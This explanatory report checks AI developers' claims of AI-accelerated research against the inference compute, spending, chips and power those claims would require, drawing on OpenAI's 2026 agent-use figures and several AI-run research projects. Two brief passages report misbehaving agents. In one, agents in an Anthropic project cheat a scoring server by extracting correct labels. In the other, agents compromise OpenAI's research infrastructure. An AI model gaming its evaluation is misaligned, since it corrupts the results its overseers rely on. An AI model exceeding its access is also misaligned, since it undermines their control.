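# Inference compute a developer would need to sustain a claimed internal AI research speedup

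## What the check compares and how it is calculated

Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those models to help build the next ones. The models write code, launch experiments and sift the results, and the companies publish figures for the share of code the models write, the increase in a researcher's output or the faster pace of progress. Outsiders can rarely verify these figures directly, but they can do some arithmetic, because AI labour requires chips, money and electricity, and a fair amount is public about how much of each a developer has.

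The check tests whether a company that says AI does much of its research could run the computing this would take. It compares the required inference, which is the computing that the claim implies, with the available inference, which is the computing that the developer's chips, spending, contracts or power could supply.

### Chips, tokens and agents

Training sets a model's internal numbers by running huge amounts of text and practice problems through it. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Developers sell most of their inference to customers. Internal inference is the part they keep for their own staff, who use it to run coding and research agents. Experiment compute is the chips used to test research ideas, including through trial training runs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits a developer's computing into seven uses, from the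 early stages of training through experiments and internal inference to serving customers. Much the same hardware can do all of these jobs, so running a coding agent for an hour leaves fewer chips for the other uses.

Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. An agent is a model running in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool (such as a command line or file editor), reads the result and decides on the next step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. On average, one developer request led to about nine model calls and eleven tool uses. At every call, the model rereads the whole session so far. The median call read 119,000 earlier tokens from a cache and 875 new ones, and produced 214. The cache stores earlier processing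 so that rereading takes little compute. Because agents make many calls and reread the session each time, they use far more tokens than chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) put agentic coding at about 1,200 times the tokens of a coding chat.

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, and an agent-workday is eight agent-hours. One person can run several agents at once, and so can use more than 24 agent-hours in a day. The heaviest one per cent of Codex users inside OpenAI regularly exceed 60 agent-hours a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

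Developers own or rent many types of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

### Four claims that sound alike

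The claim "AI now writes most of our code" gives the share of code written by AI, but not the total amount of code, the number of attempts the agents threw away, or anything about research work other than coding. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in AI research under six headings, and building software falls under only one of them; the others include choosing what to work on, monitoring training runs and interpreting results. Writing the final code also requires very little inference. If a company merges a million AI-written lines a month, at ten tokens a line, the final text is 10 million tokens. The agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded wrote about 67,000 tokens an hour, so 150 agent-hours would be enough if every token went straight into the product. Real agents spend most of their output on reasoning, tool calls and drafts, but no one outside the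 company knows how many tokens they generate for each token of final code, and without that number a share of code yields only this very low minimum.

Output uplift is how many times as much work a researcher produces with AI as without it. Estimates usually come from surveys. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers what percentage speedup they experience on each type of task, but warn that the answers are subjective and may not match objective measures of output. Even an accurate uplift figure doesn't determine how much inference is needed. A researcher might double their output with one well-used agent-hour a day or with fifty wasteful ones, so the calculation must also assume how much agent time a unit of output takes.

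Agent time per unit of human time is different because it is already a quantity of inference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Multiplying this ratio by headcount gives the total agent time per workday. The ratio does not measure the quality of the agents' work.

Pace speedup is how many times faster a developer's models improve than in a stated earlier period. For example, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at making two years of progress in one year, measured against the 2018–2024 pace. This kind of claim matters most but is the least directly tied to a number of chips. Estimating inference compute from pace requires a model of how research labour and experiment compute combine to produce progress. Economists disagree about that model, so the same claimed pace can imply very different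 amounts of labour.

### From agent time to chips and power

Once there is a figure for agent time, the rest is a chain of multiplications and one division:

```
agent-hours = researchers × agent-hours per researcher-day × days
tokens      = agent-hours × tokens per agent-hour
cost        = tokens × price per token
chips       = tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per chip
power       = chips × watts per chip
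```

Each line has a trap in it.

Agent-hours depend heavily on whether idle time is counted. In the *TraceLab* sessions, agents spent 92% of the time between a session's start and end waiting for the human. A company that counted all the time a session was open would therefore report roughly twelve times as many agent-hours as one that counted only active time. Even active time isn't all spent computing on AI chips, since tools took up about 60% of it and the model's generation about 40%.

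In the same data, the agents processed 55.1 billion tokens over 2,783 active hours, or about 20 million tokens per agent-hour. Only 187 million of those tokens were output. Counting all tokens instead of only output therefore raises the total by a factor of nearly 300, so the supply and demand sides have to use the same count. The benchmark company Artificial Analysis, in its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, includes cached input when it reports how many tokens a system handles. Ordinary variation is much smaller. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that rerunning an identical task gave a 1.34-fold spread in token use, and that cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by about 30%.

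Zhu and colleagues valued all this use at $40,400 at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay. That is about $14.50 per agent-hour, or 73 cents per million tokens. The average is so low because cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as fresh input. Applying Anthropic's Opus output price of $25 per million to all 20 million tokens per agent-hour would give about $500 an hour, more than thirty times too high. API prices are also usually higher than the developer's cost of producing the tokens, so a bill at those prices usually overstates what internal use costs the company.

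The number of chips needed depends on how much work each one can do, which varies widely. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions on different hardware to measure how many agents a system can serve at once without slowing below a set speed. On this test, NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip for its GB300 system and 1.4 for the older H200, both running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The chips' peak 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of only a few, but the number of agents differs 41-fold, so a fleet's size in H100-equivalents is a poor guide to how many agents it can run. The 41-fold gap probably overstates the newer chip's advantage. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), NVIDIA tuned the GB300 configuration itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 configuration and expects it has more room to improve. The test's sessions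 are also lighter than real use. Their mean input is 27,000 tokens per request, while the median was 88,000 in the agent traffic that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra replayed on the same model in *AgentX* (2026).

Software also affects the figure. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output on a test system by 141% but lengthened the wait for the first token.

The watts-per-chip figure should include power used outside the chip. NVIDIA's two figures for the GB300, 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt, imply about 940 watts per chip, but that measurement excludes processors, networking and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, and it uses a multiplier of 2.5 for one recent type of server.

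### An invented company, from end to end

Suppose a company has about 100 researchers and says that each uses three agent-workdays, or 24 agent-hours, a day. Using middle values for every input, that comes to 576,000 agent-hours over a year of 240 working days. At 20 million tokens an hour, the agents would use 11.5 trillion tokens a year, which would cost $8.4 million at 73 cents per million tokens.

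That single answer depends on inputs that outsiders would know little about. "About 100 researchers" may or may not include managers and infrastructure staff. "Three" could be rounded, or could leave out some tools. The agents might use few or many tokens, and the model might need little or much compute per token. The work might run around the clock or be concentrated in office hours, in which case the company needs more chips at once. The table gives a low and a high value for each input. The left-hand column always holds the value that makes the requirement smaller, so for chip speed it holds the higher number.

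| Input | For the lowest requirement | For the highest requirement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 80 | 120 | 1.5 |
| Agent-hours per researcher-day | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Working days a year | 220 | 260 | 1.2 |
| Tokens per agent-hour | 10 million | 40 million | 4 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.25 | $1.00 | 4 |
| Hours a year in which agents run | 8,760 | 2,080 | 4.2 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
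| Watts per chip, with overheads | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2 |

The values are invented, though not out of thin air. The token and price ranges bracket the averages from Zhu and colleagues. The faster chip speed is close to a rate of 53,000 tokens per second per chip that Quilici and colleagues report for one optimised system, a figure that evidently counts cached tokens. The slower speed allows for a larger model or less careful tuning. Running the chain twice gives:

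| Result | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours a year | 282,000 | 998,000 | 3.5 |
| Tokens a year | 2.8 trillion | 40 trillion | 14 |
| Cost a year | $0.7 million | $40 million | 57 |
| Tokens per second | 89,000 | 5.3 million | 60 |
| Chips | 2 | 1,070 | 600 |
| Power | 2.7 kilowatts | 3.2 megawatts | 1,200 |

Each input range spans a factor of ten or less, and most span a factor of four or less. But the ranges multiply at each step, so the final answer spans a factor of 1,200. Published estimates have the same problem. Epoch AI used a similar calculation to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI's chips could run, and its 90% interval went from 400,000 to around 300 million.

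There are two ways to narrow this range. One is to account for how unlikely the inputs are to all be at the same extreme. If each range in the power calculation were a 90% interval, independent of the others and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the logarithm of the combined ratio would be the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual ratios. The 90% interval for power would then be about 25-fold instead of 1,200-fold. That is the better range for a best guess, but it assumes the inputs are independent, and they may not be. A company with wasteful agents might well have badly tuned servers too.

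The other way is to check the extremes against physical limits. Two chips can't run a frontier model. Quilici and colleagues note that Kimi K3, an open model that they place in the same size range as Anthropic's largest, doesn't fit on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A company using a model of that size would therefore need at least two servers, so a realistic minimum is closer to 16 chips and 24 kilowatts.

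### What the comparison can refute

The check refutes a claim only if the lowest plausible requirement exceeds the highest plausible supply. The invented company's claimed speedup requires at least $700,000 of computing. If its accounts show that it spent only $500,000 on all computing last year, then either the claim is false or one of the low values in the table is too high. A convincing refutation therefore has to use assumptions that favor the company at every step, and price tokens at what they might cost the company to produce rather than at the API rate. If the accounts showed $5 million, the claim would be possible on some assumptions and impossible on others, so the check would be inconclusive. At $100 million, the company could pay for its agents even in the most expensive case.

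The supply estimate should be equally generous, because outsiders seldom know how a developer divides its chips. Chan and colleagues rate the split of computing by use as highly sensitive information, and in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing even the computing behind their main training runs. The highest plausible supply is therefore the entire fleet, as if the company had no customers and trained no models. This should include rented chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* accounts for by estimating the computing that developers use separately from what they own. When only a power figure is public, it can be converted into chips. Epoch AI does this for OpenAI, using the mix of chip models that Nvidia sold each year and the power that each needs once installed.

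This makes the test very easy to pass for a developer with a sizeable fleet. The AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. The invented company's worst case, 3.2 megawatts, would take up about 6% of a 50-megawatt site. A company with thousands of researchers would need proportionally more, but the largest developers have several big sites, and only an extravagant claim about agent time would exceed their capacity. The test is harder to pass for a small developer with modest accounts, or for a claim of pace speedup that would require an enormous amount of AI labour.

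Passing the check shows only that a claim is possible. The chips might be serving customers, or the agents might be running but achieving little. Even agents that do excellent work might not speed up the research as a whole if progress depends on something they can't supply. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer could automate nearly all of its research tasks and still see no acceleration while one step, such as setting the direction of research, depends on people. OpenAI similarly concedes, alongside its own usage figures, that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with them.

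## OpenAI's 2026 figures for agent use by its researchers

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of agents. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) called the figures "unusually granular". An outsider can use them to estimate a yearly bill for internal inference and compare it with what OpenAI spends on computing.

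Most of this use was only a few months old. The investor Tunguz puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so it grew more than 40-fold in under five months. Emberson fitted trend lines to the dollar figures and found that they had recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and outside academics, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

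OpenAI did not say how many times faster its research had become. It wrote that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" and that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 3.1 ratio measures only how long agents run, although Tunguz treats it as the basis for a claim that researchers are three times as productive. The arithmetic below therefore tests only whether OpenAI could afford the use it reports and whether its dollar and agent-hour figures are consistent, not whether its research sped up.

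### Who and what the figures count

"Researcher" here means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If those people use agents less than the scientists do, the median scientist uses more than the published median. The data cover most agent use, but some is missing because the tools keep changing. Little of the missing use can be in ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues found that, by June, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT.

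The compute used by jobs that agents launch is probably a much bigger omission. An agent might spend a few dollars on tokens to launch a training run that occupies hundreds of chips. That run counts as experiment compute, so it doesn't appear in a bill for coding agents. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose alongside Codex adoption, but OpenAI's available compute also grew significantly over the period, so it is hard to know how much of the increase is due to agents.

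OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a very small share of output tokens. Some evidence suggests that the technical help replaced human work. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and one team stopped holding office hours. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead.

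Success rates come from an AI classifier that judged only sessions whose outcome it could determine. They generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI measured by how long a human would need for the task. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes may also overstate the agents' success, since tasks with clear results are often easier to delegate. OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software.

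These rates affect costs because failed attempts also use tokens. A company whose agents fail half the time pays for roughly two attempts per finished task, which raises its dollar figures without producing any extra research. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its staff use, so its researchers also have little reason to economise.

### From two percentiles to a yearly bill

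A total requires the mean, and OpenAI gave only the median and the 90th percentile. The usual way to fill the gap is to assume a shape for the distribution. Spending of this kind is very uneven, with many light users and a few extremely heavy ones, and a log-normal curve often fits such data reasonably well. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve. Its spread, called sigma, is the standard deviation of that logarithm. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so two percentiles are enough to fix the whole curve:

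```
sigma = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28   = about 1.92
mean  = 600 × exp(sigma² ÷ 2)    = about $3,770 a day
```

The mean is more than six times the median. Over 250 working days, the mean comes to about $940,000 per researcher. At API prices, the yearly cost would be about $0.94 billion for a research organisation of 1,000 people and about $1.9 billion for one of 2,000.

Counting 250 days a year may be too few, since agents can run through weekends. Tunguz annualises the 90th percentile's $7,000 a day to about $2.5 million, which assumes 365 days; 250 days would give $1.75 million. If OpenAI averaged its daily figures over every day of the year, the annual bill should be 46% higher than a 250-day estimate.

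The figure is also a rate measured at one moment, and OpenAI had certainly not spent that much by August. When use doubles every month, total spending to date is only about 1.4 times one month's spending at the latest rate, so OpenAI's researchers had used roughly $110 million to $230 million of agent inference by mid-August. The measurement also came at an unusual time. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. Further restrictions followed on 7 August. Researchers may have used agents more or less than usual in those weeks.

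### The top tail and the headcount

Most of the spending in this estimate comes from researchers for whom OpenAI published no figures. On the fitted curve, the top 10% of researchers account for 74% of the spending and the top 1% for 34%. In an organisation of 1,000, the top 1% is ten people, who would each have to spend an average of about $129,000 a day and together over $300 million a year.

OpenAI's two percentiles set a minimum for the mean without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The mean is lowest if half the researchers used nothing, the next 40% used exactly $600 and the top tenth used exactly $7,000, which gives a mean of $940 a day. The percentiles set no maximum, because a single researcher could in principle use any amount.

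Udinmwen reports that researchers use up to $23,000 a day. If that is the most anyone uses, the log-normal curve greatly overstates use by the heaviest users, and capping it at $23,000 lowers the mean to about $2,500. But the figure dates from November, after three more months of growth, and it could instead be the new 90th percentile, in which case the top of the distribution is still unknown.

| Assumption about the heaviest users | Mean per day | Yearly bill, 1,000 researchers | Yearly bill, 2,000 researchers |
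|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean the two percentiles allow | $940 | $0.24 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Log-normal, capped at $23,000 | $2,500 | $0.63 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Log-normal | $3,770 | $0.94 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Log-normal, with the top 1% using twice as much | $5,050 | $1.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

Johnston and colleagues report figures that can be used to check the shape of the distribution, though they cover hours instead of dollars and all of OpenAI's staff instead of its researchers. On 11 June the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile were averaging about 71 hours a day. A log-normal curve through those points has a sigma of 1.44. That distribution is still very uneven, but less so than the one for researchers' spending, which has a sigma of 1.92. With a sigma of 1.44 and a median of $600, the 90th percentile would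 be about $3,800, little more than half of what OpenAI reports. So either agent use varies more among researchers than among the staff as a whole, or the heaviest users' agents also cost more per hour, or both.

Headcount is the other weak input. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000, with the new hires spread across product development, engineering, research and sales. Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in July, still gives roughly 4,500. Both sources count the whole company, and the 1,000 and 2,000 in the table are guesses at the size of its research organisation, equal to 22% and 44% of 4,500. The company total is an upper limit on the number of researchers. If all 4,500 employees were researchers in OpenAI's broad sense, the log-normal estimate would be $4.2 billion a year.

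### Converting dollars to tokens

Price lists charge separately for new input, cached input (text the agent is rereading) and output, which is the most expensive. Even at its steep discount, cached input makes up most of an agent's bill, as the sessions in *TraceLab* show. Quartz (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's mid-tier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Applying those prices to the median *TraceLab* call, with cached input at a tenth of the input price, gives:

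| Kind of token | Tokens in the median call | Price per million | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 119,000 | $0.30 | 3.6 cents | 86% |
| New input | 875 | $3.00 | 0.3 cents | 6% |
| Output | 214 | $15.00 | 0.3 cents | 8% |

The whole call costs about 4 cents, or 35 cents per million tokens of all kinds. Without a cache, the call would cost 36 cents, nearly nine times as much. The *TraceLab* developers actually averaged 73 cents per million tokens. They used a mix of models, and agents sometimes have to reread a session at full price, for example when the cache has expired.

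The median OpenAI researcher's $600 a day buys about 820 million tokens at 73 cents per million tokens, or 1.7 billion at 35 cents. The 90th percentile's $7,000 a day buys 10 to 20 billion. For 1,000 researchers, the bill estimated from a log-normal distribution of spending corresponds to 1,300 to 2,700 trillion tokens a year.

Output is easier to estimate, because the median call's mix at 35 cents and *TraceLab*'s overall mix at 73 cents both give about 3 million output tokens for $600 a day. That is over 2 million words a day from the median researcher's agents, and a person could read only a small fraction of them.

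Anthropic's prices are a stand-in, since OpenAI's researchers presumably use OpenAI's models. After a round of price cuts in July, OpenAI's Terra model costs less than Sonnet, according to Quartz. Researchers would get more tokens for $600 with Terra than with Sonnet, but fewer with a model that costs more than Sonnet. If prices fell while dollar use was doubling, token use grew faster than dollar use.

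### What the tokens cost OpenAI

Fortune's September article described the $600 as "computing costs". OpenAI described it as inference "at API prices", and its own cost is lower because those prices also help cover salaries, training and any profit.

The best public evidence on the difference is OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue from paying customers left after paying for the computing that serves them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* relays late-2025 reporting by The Information that the margin was by then better than Anthropic's. At a 50% margin, $600 of tokens costs OpenAI $300 to produce, and at 70% it costs $180. Across that range of margins, the log-normal bill of $0.94 billion to $1.9 billion falls to between $0.3 billion and $0.9 billion.

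This adjustment is rough. The margin is an average over subscribers and API customers, and heavy subscribers may pay much less per token than the API price, so the margin on API sales alone could be higher. Price cuts since then would tend to lower it. Researchers may also use new models that OpenAI has not yet learned to serve cheaply, or that have no API price, in which case OpenAI must have chosen a price for them.

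If OpenAI is short of chips, the unadjusted API price measures the opportunity cost of internal use, because every token its researchers use is one it can't sell. But that price isn't the right number for testing whether the company could run the agents, because forgone sales don't use up chips.

### The bill against OpenAI's spending and chips

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At API prices, the log-normal estimate of the bill for 1,000 to 2,000 researchers is 2% to 4% of the 2026 commitment. At production cost, which is the fairer comparison with what OpenAI pays for computing, it is 0.6% to 2%.

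Some of the $50 billion pays for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development. If the same split held in 2026, the research half would be about $25 billion, and the bill at API prices would be 4% to 8% of it. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites the Financial Times's figure of about $19 billion for OpenAI's 2025 research and development, which includes more than computing. The bill at API prices is 5% to 10% of that sum, although this compares a mid-2026 rate of use with 2025 spending.

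An estimate based on OpenAI's total chip fleet gives a similar result. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI rents most of these chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

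At 73 cents per million tokens, the log-normal bill implies an average of 41 to 82 million tokens a second. Handling that load would take about 800 to 16,000 chips if each processed 5,000 to 50,000 tokens a second, the range used earlier for the invented company. Even if each chip were equivalent to three H100s, they would make up less than 3% of the December 2025 fleet. If the work were concentrated in office hours, the peak would require about four times as many chips. OpenAI also had more computing capacity by mid-August than in December, with almost 4 gigawatts of power if its power kept tripling each year.

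OpenAI can also shift its research chips between uses quickly. In a week after the 7 August restrictions on a model called Astra, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. A company that can move chips this fast could take some from experiments to run more agents.

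OpenAI's reported use passes the check easily. To reach $50 billion a year at API prices, 1,000 researchers would have to average $200,000 each a day, about 53 times the log-normal mean. The growth rate would be harder to sustain. If use kept doubling every month from mid-August, the bill would reach $50 billion a year between early January and early February 2027. Growth would have to slow before then unless the price per token fell sharply. It may already have slowed, because if Udinmwen's $23,000 is the new 90th percentile, that percentile rose about 3.3-fold in three months, compared with eightfold under monthly doubling.

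### Do the dollars and the agent-hours agree?

OpenAI reported both what its agents cost and how long they ran, so the two figures can be checked against each other. At eight hours per workday, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per day. Dividing the log-normal mean cost by 24.8 gives about $152 per agent-hour. The average in *TraceLab* was $14.50, less than a tenth as much.

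An overestimate for the heaviest users can't explain the whole gap. With a median of $600 a day and a 90th percentile of $7,000, the mean must be at least $940. Spread over the average of 25 agent-hours a day that OpenAI reports, that is $38 per agent-hour, compared with $14.50 in *TraceLab*. So either an agent-hour at OpenAI costs at least two and a half times as much as one in *TraceLab*, or the dollar and hour figures don't cover the same work.

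A call of 120,000 tokens costs about 9 cents at 73 cents per million. An agent making one call every five seconds, which is fast, would make 720 calls an hour and cost $63, so a quick agent could plausibly reach $38 an hour at ordinary prices. The *TraceLab* agents made roughly one call every 22 seconds of active time. To reach $152 an hour, an agent would need to make a call every two seconds, including the time its tools take to run, and in *TraceLab* the tools took up more than half of the active time.

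OpenAI's agents may well use more expensive tokens than that. Its researchers have the newest models and no usage limits, and a model priced at four times the *TraceLab* average would make $152 an hour plausible. Longer sessions would also raise the hourly cost, since every call would reread more text. The count of agent-hours may also be too low. A main agent can start subagents to work on parts of a task. OpenAI includes them when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, but it doesn't specify whether the 3.1 ratio includes their running time. If each counted hour left out four subagent-hours of similar cost, $152 per counted hour would be about $30 per hour of actual agent time.

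The log-normal curve fitted to Johnston and colleagues' June figures has a mean of about 7 agent-hours a day for all staff, just under one workday. OpenAI separately reports that agent runtime in the research organisation overtook human working time sometime after the start of June. The two accounts are consistent, since researchers use agents more than most employees, but both rest on the company's own records. Agent-hours roughly tripled between the time they overtook human hours and mid-August. Monthly doubling over two months or more would have at least quadrupled spending. The cost of an agent-hour therefore seems to have risen over the summer, which would happen if researchers were moving to more expensive models or longer sessions.

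Knowing the mean daily spending per researcher at OpenAI would settle much of this. A mean near $1,000 would put the cost of an agent-hour at about $40 and cut the estimated bill to roughly a quarter. A mean of $10,000 would put it at about $400, which at *TraceLab* prices would require every running agent to make more than one call a second. Unless OpenAI's tokens cost many times the *TraceLab* prices, its count of agent-hours would then have to omit a large part of the work its researchers were paying for.

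## What single AI-run research projects have cost

OpenAI's figures show how much inference its researchers use, but not how much research they get for it. To test a claim about research output, an outsider also needs to know what a piece of research costs, which is the most uncertain input in the calculation. Costs are public for only a few projects. The successful ones cost between $18,000 and several million dollars, while others cost thousands of dollars and found almost nothing.

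### Agent-hours and elapsed hours

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Each training method was scored from 0 to 1, where 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97.

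The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. Those hours equal 100 eight-hour workdays, compared with 14 workdays for the two humans. According to Anthropic, the $18,000 paid for both tokens and model training, so it includes experiment compute. The experiments were cheap because the models were small. The strong model had 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. If the tokens cost $14.50 per agent-hour, the average in *TraceLab*, they came to $11,600 and the training to $6,400, though that split is only a guess.

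The score of 0.97 somewhat overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, and they found ways to cheat, such as extracting correct labels from it or keeping the luckiest of many training runs. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the cause was their poor adaptation of the method rather than a fundamental limit. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, which made progress much faster.

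A second Anthropic project cost far more per hour. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how agents running a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Their attack breaks the smallest version of HAWK in about 2^38 steps, when it should have taken about 2^64. Finding, developing and verifying it took about 60 hours and $100,000 at API prices, or roughly $1,700 an hour. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

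The $1,700 an hour for HAWK almost certainly covers more than one agent. The 60 hours appear to be elapsed time, during which several agents worked at once, and Anthropic doesn't say how many. That hourly total would cover about 75 agents at $22.50 each, or 11 at the roughly $150 per agent-hour that OpenAI's figures imply. The weak-to-strong project cost $150 per elapsed hour, so HAWK cost about 11 times as much per hour, not 75 times. The HAWK figure covers only API use, so it leaves out the cost of the computers that ran the agents' mathematical software.

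Anthropic gives a token count for a companion project, in which Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES by a factor of 200 to 800. This project also cost about $100,000. The agents wrote a billion output tokens in about a week, or around 6 million an hour, which is as much as 90 of the *TraceLab* agents would write. During the main search, a researcher sent only three substantive prompts, each essentially an instruction to keep looking for something new. The $100,000 does not include the several hundred hours Anthropic's staff then spent learning enough cryptography to check the result and write the paper.

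### Pricing the Navier–Stokes run

Confusing the two kinds of hour can ruin an estimate, as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's agents proved that they can, producing infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the size of the successful group as about 10,000 agents running at once, and the time from the first launch to the proof as 88 hours. Pricing that at the two hourly rates above gives:

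```
10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours
880,000 × $22.50         = about $20 million
880,000 × $1,700         = about $1.5 billion
```

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so the second estimate is far too high. It multiplies the HAWK rate by 10,000, although that rate already covers a whole team of agents. Multiplying the rate by 88 elapsed hours instead gives $150,000, which is far too low because the HAWK team was much smaller than OpenAI's.

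Token counts give a better estimate. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The software developer Willison (2026) priced the 300 billion at $15 million using the API rate for GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would have cost $6.5 million. However, OpenAI used a stronger internal model with no public price, and this estimate excludes input tokens. In the AES project, the total cost was $100 per million output tokens. At that ratio, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost $13 million.

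The $20 million estimate is probably too high because the 10,000 agents didn't all run for 88 hours. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* put the number at "as many as" 10,000. A group of nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems only after that. If the Euler group started at the beginning of the 88 hours and the large group ran only for the remaining 38, the total was 380,000 agent-hours, or $8.6 million at $22.50 per agent-hour.

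People did more here than in the AES project. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave groups of agents different versions of the question, moved agents to the most promising problem and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. They began after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumour traced back to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who, according to Willison, had worked on related problems for almost a year with heavy use of Claude and Codex. OpenAI maintains that its researchers and agents did not see that work before its release. But believing that AI could now solve such problems may have saved OpenAI some money, since it could commit thousands of agents without first running years of smaller attempts.

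The table lists these projects with the two averages from earlier sections. The costs for the Navier–Stokes project are the two token-based estimates, and its agent-hours range from 380,000 to 880,000.

| Work | Cost | What the cost covers | Per elapsed hour | Per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceLab* coding sessions | $40,400 | Tokens | – | $14.50 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | $18,000 | Tokens and model training | $150 | $22.50 |
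| AES attack | $100,000 | Tokens | $600 | Unknown |
| HAWK attack | $100,000 | Tokens | $1,700 | Unknown |
| Navier–Stokes proof | $6.5–13 million | Tokens | $74,000–148,000 | $7–34 |
| OpenAI researchers, August 2026 | $3,770 per person per day | Tokens | – | $150 |

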